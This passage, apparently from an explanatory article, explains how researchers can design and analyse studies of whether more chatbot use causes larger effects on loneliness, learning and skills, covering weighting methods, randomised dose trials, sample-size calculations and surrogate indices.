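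Suppose a study has an 80% chance of finding that heavier users are lonelier if AI makes people lonelier, and a 70% chance if it doesn't, because lonely people choose to use it more. The finding is then only 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14 times as likely if AI makes people lonelier, so someone who began with a 50% belief that it does should raise that belief to only 53%. If the second chance were 10% instead of 70%, the ratio would be 8 and the belief should rise to 89%. The link between use and loneliness in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues is much closer to the first case, because participants chose how many minutes to use AI.

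Chatbot use could also be harmful even if heavier users fare no worse. If people who feel worse after using a chatbot cut down, the heaviest users will mostly be those it doesn't harm.

### When earlier use affects later use

In the loneliness example, a researcher who measured loneliness before people started using the chatbot could compare equally lonely people and correctly find no effect. This is harder when use continues for months, because loneliness may be both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use:

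use in month 1 → loneliness at the midpoint → use in month 2

If midpoint loneliness also affects final loneliness, it is a confounder for use in month 2, which is a reason to adjust for it. But it is also a mediator for use in month 1, and adjusting for it would hide that month's effect.

In another invented study, 400 of 800 people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot in month 1. By the midpoint, 75% of these users are lonely, compared with 25% of the others. In month 2, people choose for themselves, and 75% of the lonely people use the chatbot, compared with 25% of the rest. Chatbot use in month 2 has no effect on loneliness. Everyone who was lonely at the midpoint ends with a loneliness score of 40, and everyone else ends with 20.

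| Use in month 1, month 2 | Not lonely, lonely at the midpoint | Average final score | After weighting: not lonely, lonely | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 225, 25 | 22 | 300, 100 | 25 |
| No, yes | 75, 75 | 30 | 300, 100 | 25 |
| Yes, no | 75, 75 | 30 | 100, 300 | 35 |
| Yes, yes | 25, 225 | 38 | 100, 300 | 35 |

The first month of AI use adds ten points and the second adds none, but in the unweighted averages each month appears to add eight, giving a straight dose-response line. Adjusting for loneliness at the midpoint hides the first month's effect. Everyone who was lonely at that point scores 40 and everyone else scores 20, regardless of their AI use, so neither month appears to matter.

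*Marginal structural models*, which the epidemiologist James Robins and his colleagues developed in the late 1990s, solve this problem by giving people different weights. A person counts for more if their pattern of use was unlikely given their circumstances:

wᵢ = 1 / [P(A₁ = aᵢ₁ | L₁) × P(A₂ = aᵢ₂ | A₁, L₁, L₂) × …]

Aₜ is chatbot use in period t, aᵢₜ is person i's actual use in that period, and Lₜ is the set of confounders measured just before the period. Each probability is the chance that someone with the same history would have used the chatbot as person i did.

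In the example, a lonely person had a 25% chance of not using the chatbot in month 2, so a lonely non-user counts as 1 / 0.25 = 4 people. A lonely user counts as 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33. The coin toss in month 1 doubles everyone's weight, but the table leaves this out because it doesn't affect the averages. After weighting, among people with the same use in month 1, loneliness at the midpoint is equally common in those who used the chatbot in month 2 and those who didn't. The weighted averages then show the true effect of each month.

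In practice, researchers usually replace the 1 at the top of the formula with the probability of the person's use given only their earlier use. These "stabilised" weights vary less, which tends to make the estimates more precise. The researchers then fit a model to the weighted data, for example one based on cumulative dose:

E[Y(a₁, …, aₜ)] = β₀ + β₁ × (a₁ + … + aₜ)

The left side is the average outcome if everyone had the history of use a₁ to aₜ, and β₁ is the effect of each additional unit of use. For the estimate to be correct, several assumptions must hold:

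1. The researchers have measured everything that affects both the next period's use and the outcome.
2. People with any given history have some chance of each level of use. If 99% of lonely people used the chatbot, each lonely non-user would count as 100 people, and a handful of them could determine the result.
3. The exposure is well defined. If an hour of companionship and an hour of coding have different effects, "one more hour" has no single effect to estimate.
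4. The models for the probability of use and for the outcome are correct.

The cumulative-dose model would fail the last condition in the invented study. Because it gives equal weight to use in months 1 and 2, it would estimate that each month adds five points.

Folk and Dunn's panel has the repeated measurements this method needs, including chatbot use, isolation and some life events. But their surveys were four months apart. If someone fell ill in February, felt lonely in March and started talking to a chatbot in April, a survey in May would record the loneliness and the chatbot use together, and weighting couldn't recover which came first.

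## Which study designs could show a dose-response relationship?

Surveys of heavy users can't show whether more AI use causes larger effects, and randomly assigning access to AI isn't enough to show this either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the best level of use, because workers chose when and how to use the AI assistant.

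Studies often fall back on comparing heavier and lighter users within the AI group. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) made this comparison among 107 people who had discussed their goals with a chatbot for about 22 minutes on average. Longer conversations were barely associated with progress (correlation 0.09), and the researchers say the comparison doesn't establish a dose-response relationship. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have established one, because people chose how long to talk.

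Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the amount of use, or something that changes it. The table lists the designs from strongest to weakest for this purpose.

| What researchers randomise | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Several amounts of use | The shape of the curve across those amounts |
| Minutes, spacing and task, each separately | Which of the three matters, and whether they interact |
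| Several lengths of abstention | How regular users change as a break gets longer |
| The date when access starts | The effect of having had access for longer |
| Each day's use or limit | Effects that appear within hours or days |
| A price, quota or reminder | The average effect of use among people who respond to it |

### Several amounts of use

The most direct design randomly assigns people to different doses, as exercise researchers have done. In a trial published in 2007, Timothy Church and colleagues randomly assigned 464 inactive, overweight women to no exercise or to one of three weekly amounts of supervised exercise for six months. Relative to the control group, fitness rose by about 4%, 6% and 8%, from the lowest amount to the highest. Because the amounts were assigned at random, the gradient can't have come from fitter or keener women choosing to do more.

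A trial needs at least three levels of exposure to detect a curve, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose that 30 minutes of AI use a day raises a skill by 0.2 SD and 90 minutes lowers it by 0.2 SD. Researchers who compared only 0 and 30 minutes would conclude that AI helps the skill, and those who compared only 0 and 90 would conclude that AI harms it. A trial with all three levels would detect the curve, but the peak could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 90 minutes. More levels narrow that range, which is why Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth.

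The closest AI example of an experiment that varies the amount of use is a small pilot, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 24 students to write an essay with no chatbot, with up to three prompts, or with unlimited prompts. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3).

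The doses were also closer than "limited" and "unlimited" suggest. Students with limited access used 2.5 prompts on average, and those with unlimited access used 4.5. The limited chatbot also kept its replies under 100 words and was instructed to give general guidance instead of direct answers, so any difference between the groups could come from the kind of help instead of the amount. A cleaner trial would give everyone the same chatbot and vary only the number of prompts.

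### Minutes, spacing and task

A *factorial* trial randomly assigns people to every combination of several factors. Kirk and colleagues crossed five strengths of warmth with two topics and two memory settings, which makes 20 combinations, but kept the schedule of conversations the same in all of them. A trial of amount and spacing could use these four schedules:

| | One session a week | Six sessions a week |
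|---|---|---|
| **30 minutes a week** | 1 × 30 minutes | 6 × 5 minutes |
| **120 minutes a week** | 1 × 120 minutes | 6 × 20 minutes |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of total time, and comparing the columns shows the effect of spacing when total time is the same. Giving half of each group language practice and the other half companionship chat would also show the effect of the task. However, researchers can't vary total time, number of sessions and session length independently, because any two of them determine the third. A benefit from six sessions a week could therefore come from frequent use or from short sessions.

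Factorial trials are efficient because every person counts towards every comparison. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 SD takes about 174 people on each side of a comparison, or 348 in total. Three separate trials of time, spacing and task would need 1,044 people, while one factorial trial could test all three with 348.

But this saving doesn't apply to interactions, such as whether extra time is harmful only when people spend it on companionship. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large. A factorial trial big enough to detect main effects will usually be too small to show whether an hour of one kind of use has the same effect as an hour of another.

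### Several lengths of abstention

Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment compared a 14-day break from AI with a one-day break, which gives only two points on a dose-response curve. Breaks of 1, 7, 14 and 28 days could show whether the reduction in loneliness levels off.

If everyone stopped using AI on the same day and took the survey on day 28, people with a seven-day break would already have been using AI again for three weeks. The comparison would then mix the length of the break with the time since it ended. Researchers can avoid this by starting the longer breaks earlier, so that all of them end on the same day. A second survey some weeks later is also worthwhile, because some differences may not show up in the first. Zhao and colleagues found only at the follow-up that the two-week group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group (by 0.18 SD each).

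This design randomises the number of days people go without AI, so the hours of use they give up depend on how much they usually use it. A 14-day break removes 3.5 hours of use for someone who averages 15 minutes a day and 28 hours for someone who averages two hours. Longer breaks also deter more people. Researchers can keep the groups comparable by recruiting only people who would accept the longest break, but this excludes those who would find it hardest to stop. The results would apply to regular users who stop, not to people who start.

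### Different starting dates

If everyone will eventually get access to AI, researchers can randomise when each group starts. If three groups start at the beginning of January, February and March, they will have had access for three, two and one months by the end of March, when they can all take the same test on the same day. But the comparison with people who have no access ends once the last group starts, so researchers can learn little from this design about effects that take years. People who are waiting may also use other chatbots, and the earliest group may have learned on an older model.

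Companies often stagger changes without randomising them. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Headquarters later halved the target, but branches told their staff at different times. The researchers compared branches that had switched to the lower target with those that hadn't, and estimated that it reduced use by 29 queries per person a month. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

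Local managers decided when to switch, so better-run branches may have switched sooner. This is less likely to explain the result because sales had followed similar trends across branches before the switch. Some other change that came at the same time as the new target could still explain it.

The bigger problem is that the number of queries is a poor measure of dose. Under the original target, 12% of employees who used the assistant sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. These queries accounted for about 90% of the fall in use, while the number of useful ones hardly changed. The result is therefore good evidence that the quota wasted people's time, but not that using AI less for real work increases sales.

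### Changing the dose from day to day

In a *micro-randomised trial*, software repeatedly assigns each participant to a condition at random, so the same person experiences different conditions. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. After each practice session with a simulated patient, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. This typically happened seven times per student. Students rated the review 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it combined AI feedback with reflection on particular replies than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback.

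The trial detected this with few people because each student contributed several sessions. However, students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, which could bias the comparison if the activity affected who answered. The activity that students rated highest was also followed by a significant drop in strong questions in the next practice session, so students can rate an activity highly even when their skill declines afterward.

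To study the amount of use, researchers could randomly set each day's limit on AI use at 0 or 60 minutes and measure participants' mood every evening. Comparing the days that follow a 60-minute limit with the days that follow a 0-minute limit would also show how much of any effect carries over to the next day.

Tossing a coin each day to decide whether a person gets AI would reveal little about months of heavy use, because everyone would end up with a similar total. Over 30 days, about 95% of people would get between 10 and 20 days with AI. Researchers could increase the contrast by giving some people AI on 20% of days (about 6 days) and others on 80% (about 24 days). One trial would then randomise both the daily dose and the cumulative dose.

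### Prices, quotas and reminders

If researchers can't set people's use directly, they can randomise something that influences it. This is an *encouragement design*, and statisticians call the encouragement an *instrument*. In a 2022 study of smartphones, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid randomly chosen people to spend less time on social media. These people cut their use by nearly an hour a day and still used social media less than the control group after the payments stopped.

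The calculation is similar to the one for the complier effect. If a reminder raises AI use by ten minutes a day and loneliness by 0.02 SD, the estimated effect is 0.002 SD per daily minute. This estimate averages people who went from 0 to 10 minutes with people who went from 90 to 100, so it can't show whether the effect per minute changes as use increases. To measure that, researchers would need encouragements that change use at different levels, such as a free subscription for people who rarely use AI and a payment for heavy users who stay under an hour.

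Weak encouragements also require large samples. If a reminder gets 20% of people to start using a chatbot, and using it changes their outcome by 0.3 SD, the difference between the groups is only 0.06 SD. Detecting that takes about 4,400 people per group.

The exclusion restriction can also fail, as with the quota studied by Gong and colleagues. Salespeople had been spending time on pointless queries to meet the target. Dividing the 7% rise in sales by the 29 fewer queries would suggest that each query reduces a salesperson's monthly sales by about 0.24%, but a useful query may have had the opposite effect.

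### A trial of four daily allowances

Suppose researchers want to know how the amount of AI help affects what people learn on a beginners' programming course. They could run a trial in five steps:

1. For two weeks, record everyone's usual AI use, and test their programming without AI.
2. Randomly assign each person an allowance of 0, 10, 30 or 90 minutes a day, balancing the groups on test scores and usual use.
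3. For 12 weeks, provide a single version of a chatbot on a site that logs use and closes when the day's allowance runs out.
4. At week 12, test everyone on new problems without AI.
5. End access for all groups, and test them again on fresh problems at week 16.

In these invented results, scores are differences from the group with no allowance.

| Allowance | Average logged use | Week 12 | Week 16 |
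|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD |
| 30 minutes | 22 minutes | +0.20 SD | +0.18 SD |
| 90 minutes | 41 minutes | −0.10 SD | +0.15 SD |

At week 12, the curve is an inverted U, and a 90-minute allowance appears to harm learning. At week 16, the 90-minute group is well ahead of the group that had no AI, and the curve appears to level off at higher doses rather than fall. The 90-minute group may have been struggling with the sudden loss of help at week 12, or they may have caught up afterwards by practising alone. Either way, a trial that ended at week 12 would have given the wrong impression of the lasting effect.

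The 90-minute group averaged 41 minutes of use, so the trial shows the effect of allowing people up to 90 minutes of AI use, rather than the effect of using it for that long. A school setting a limit needs to know the effect of the allowance. Requiring people to use all 90 minutes might only produce filler, as the query quota did. Comparing heavier and lighter users within the group would bring back self-selection.

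Participants have to take the tests without AI because AI help can raise performance without improving skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in which AI access raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations but made no detectable difference on an unaided test straight afterwards.

The unaided tests must also match one another. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reanalysed data from 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. She notes that this gap can't be attributed to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

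Someone with no allowance may open ChatGPT in another window. To check whether use of other chatbots had distorted their results, Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI, and their main findings held up. But they used each person's earliest answer about frequency, so they couldn't detect changes during the trial. In an allowance trial, people who reach a ten-minute limit have a reason to use another chatbot more, so researchers should ask about outside use every week.

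### How many people the trial needs

The number of people required depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

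| True difference | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 252 |
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 696 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 6,272 |

A study needs four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large. Learning experiments have often found effects of around 0.4 SD, but Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 SD in studies of ordinary AI use, which requires thousands of participants. Effects tend to be smaller in everyday use because people's exposure varies more and researchers measure it less accurately.

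If 20% of people drop out, a trial that needs 1,568 people per group must recruit 1,960. A good baseline test, given before people receive any AI, can greatly reduce the number needed. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the requirement by 0.7² = 49%, from 1,568 to about 800 per group.

A bend in the curve needs its own calculation. If the effect of an allowance followed a straight line, the 30-minute group would score a third of the way from the 0-minute group to the 90-minute group. The size of the bend is the distance from that point:

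bend = score at 30 − (⅔ × score at 0 + ⅓ × score at 90)

In the invented results at week 12, this is 0.20 − (0 − 0.033) ≈ 0.23 SD, which takes about 224 people per group to detect. Detecting the difference of 0.10 SD between the 0-minute and 10-minute groups would take 1,568 per group. A trial with 400 people per group could therefore establish that the relationship is curved without showing whether ten minutes is better than none. Four groups give six possible comparisons between pairs, so researchers should also choose their main test in advance to avoid picking out a result that arose by chance.

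### Predicting effects that take years

Few researchers can keep people on a fixed allowance for three years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate long-run effects from short-run results. It needs a second dataset, from people outside the trial, that includes both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In the second dataset, work out how the short-run measures predict the long-run outcome.
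2. Use that formula to predict a long-run outcome for each person in the trial. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction between the randomised groups.

Suppose the second dataset follows programming students for three years. For each SD that a student scores higher on a test at three months, their skill at three years is 0.5 SD higher. For each SD more that they rely on AI at three months, it is 0.2 SD lower. If a trial finds that an allowance lowers test scores by 0.10 SD and raises reliance by 0.30 SD, the predicted long-run effect is:

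0.5 × (−0.10) + (−0.2) × 0.30 = −0.11 SD

Besides randomisation, the method depends on two assumptions. *Comparability* means that the short-run measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. *Surrogacy* means that the short-run measures capture AI's whole effect on the outcome, so also knowing who had AI wouldn't improve the prediction. If AI also made students lose interest in programming, and nobody measured interest, the index would miss that part of the harm.

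Hidden common causes can also bias the estimate. If motivated students score higher at three months and learn more over three years, the formula gives the early test too much weight. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this confounding leads researchers to overestimate long-run effects.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first three months predicted a rise of 1.1 points, while one based on the first 18 months predicted 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. The 18-month index's accuracy depends on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same data would be compatible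 with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

The method has performed less well elsewhere. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine trials in poorer countries with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. On average, it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD, probably in part because the short-run measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked. An error of that size is small relative to a large effect, but it would halve the estimate of a 0.1 SD effect.

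Technology companies have compared short and long experiments more often than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

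But early effects do sometimes reverse. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. These experiments also mostly measured engagement and revenue, so they provide little evidence about whether early effects on skill or loneliness reverse.

AI use poses a particular problem for this method because people usually keep using AI. A surrogate index based on three months of data could predict the lasting effect of those three months, but people who use AI for three years receive another 33 months of exposure that the early measures can't reflect. Sigerson and colleagues list such persistent treatments among the unsolved problems and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

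### Practical limits

People with no exposure to AI are increasingly hard to find. Kirk and colleagues recruited British adults to match the national census for their month-long trial, and 33% of them had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. People who have never used a chatbot may differ from everyone else in age, work or attitude. For most participants, a dose of zero therefore means stopping their use of AI, which brings effects of withdrawal and disrupted habits.

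People can also be exposed to AI indirectly, through others who use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomised both doctors and patients. Of 179 doctors, 117 saw some patients with access to a medical chatbot and some without, and 62 saw only patients without it. Comparing the patients without access across the two groups can show whether doctors changed their practice because other patients had used AI. Researchers could test for similar effects in schools by varying the share of each class that gets a chatbot.

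Assigning people to heavy use raises ethical problems if researchers suspect it is harmful. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and informed consent, monitored participants throughout, and kept conversations to 5 to 10 minutes. Asking lonely people to spend three hours a day with a companion chatbot would be much harder to justify. Researchers can instead recruit people who already use one for two hours a day and randomly assign them to continue, cut down to one hour, or cut down to 20 minutes. This design doesn't require anyone to increase their use, but the results would apply only to people who were already heavy users.

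Researchers can keep participants on the same AI model for a 12-week trial, but over several years the model would become increasingly outdated, and the company might withdraw it. If researchers allow updates, they estimate the effect of a particular sequence of models. That may be closer to what people experience, but another group starting a year later would receive a different sequence.

Demanding schedules don't always make more people drop out. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of people completed a month of weekday conversations, and 87% of those with a single conversation completed the follow-up. It is more worrying when groups lose different shares of people. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 76% of the two-week group answered the survey two weeks after the break, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Paying all groups equally for answering surveys and continuing to survey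 people who break the rules would help limit such gaps.

Independent researchers also depend on AI companies for accurate logs unless they provide the chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues avoided this by running their own platform for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. To make switching to it easier, they asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences that their usual chatbot had written.

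AI companies could run these trials much more easily. According to Sigerson and colleagues, online platforms with more than ten million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 experiments a year. An AI company could randomly vary the daily message limit for users who consent, while outside researchers test their skills or survey their mood. But linking chat logs to test scores could expose people to surveillance. For studies of students, Fan says participants should be able to opt out without academic penalty, teachers who give grades should not control the data, and researchers should keep it only for a limited time.

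### What every study should report

Even researchers who can't randomise the amount of use can describe it well enough for others to compare their results. At a minimum, they should report:

1. **Assigned dose:** the session length, frequency and total duration that they asked of each group.
2. **Delivered and received dose:** the average and spread in each group, and the share of people with no exposure.
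3. **Choice:** which parts of the exposure they randomised and which parts participants chose.
4. **Earlier exposure:** each person's tenure and usual amount of use before the study.
5. **Outside use:** other AI that people used during the study, including in the control group, measured more than once.
6. **Description of the use:** the details that define an hour of it, such as the tasks, the model version and the rule for calculating time, along with how much work people handed over.
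7. **Dropout:** how many people left each group, when they left, and how much AI they had used by then.
8. **Timing:** how long after the last use the researchers measured each outcome, and whether people had AI during the test.
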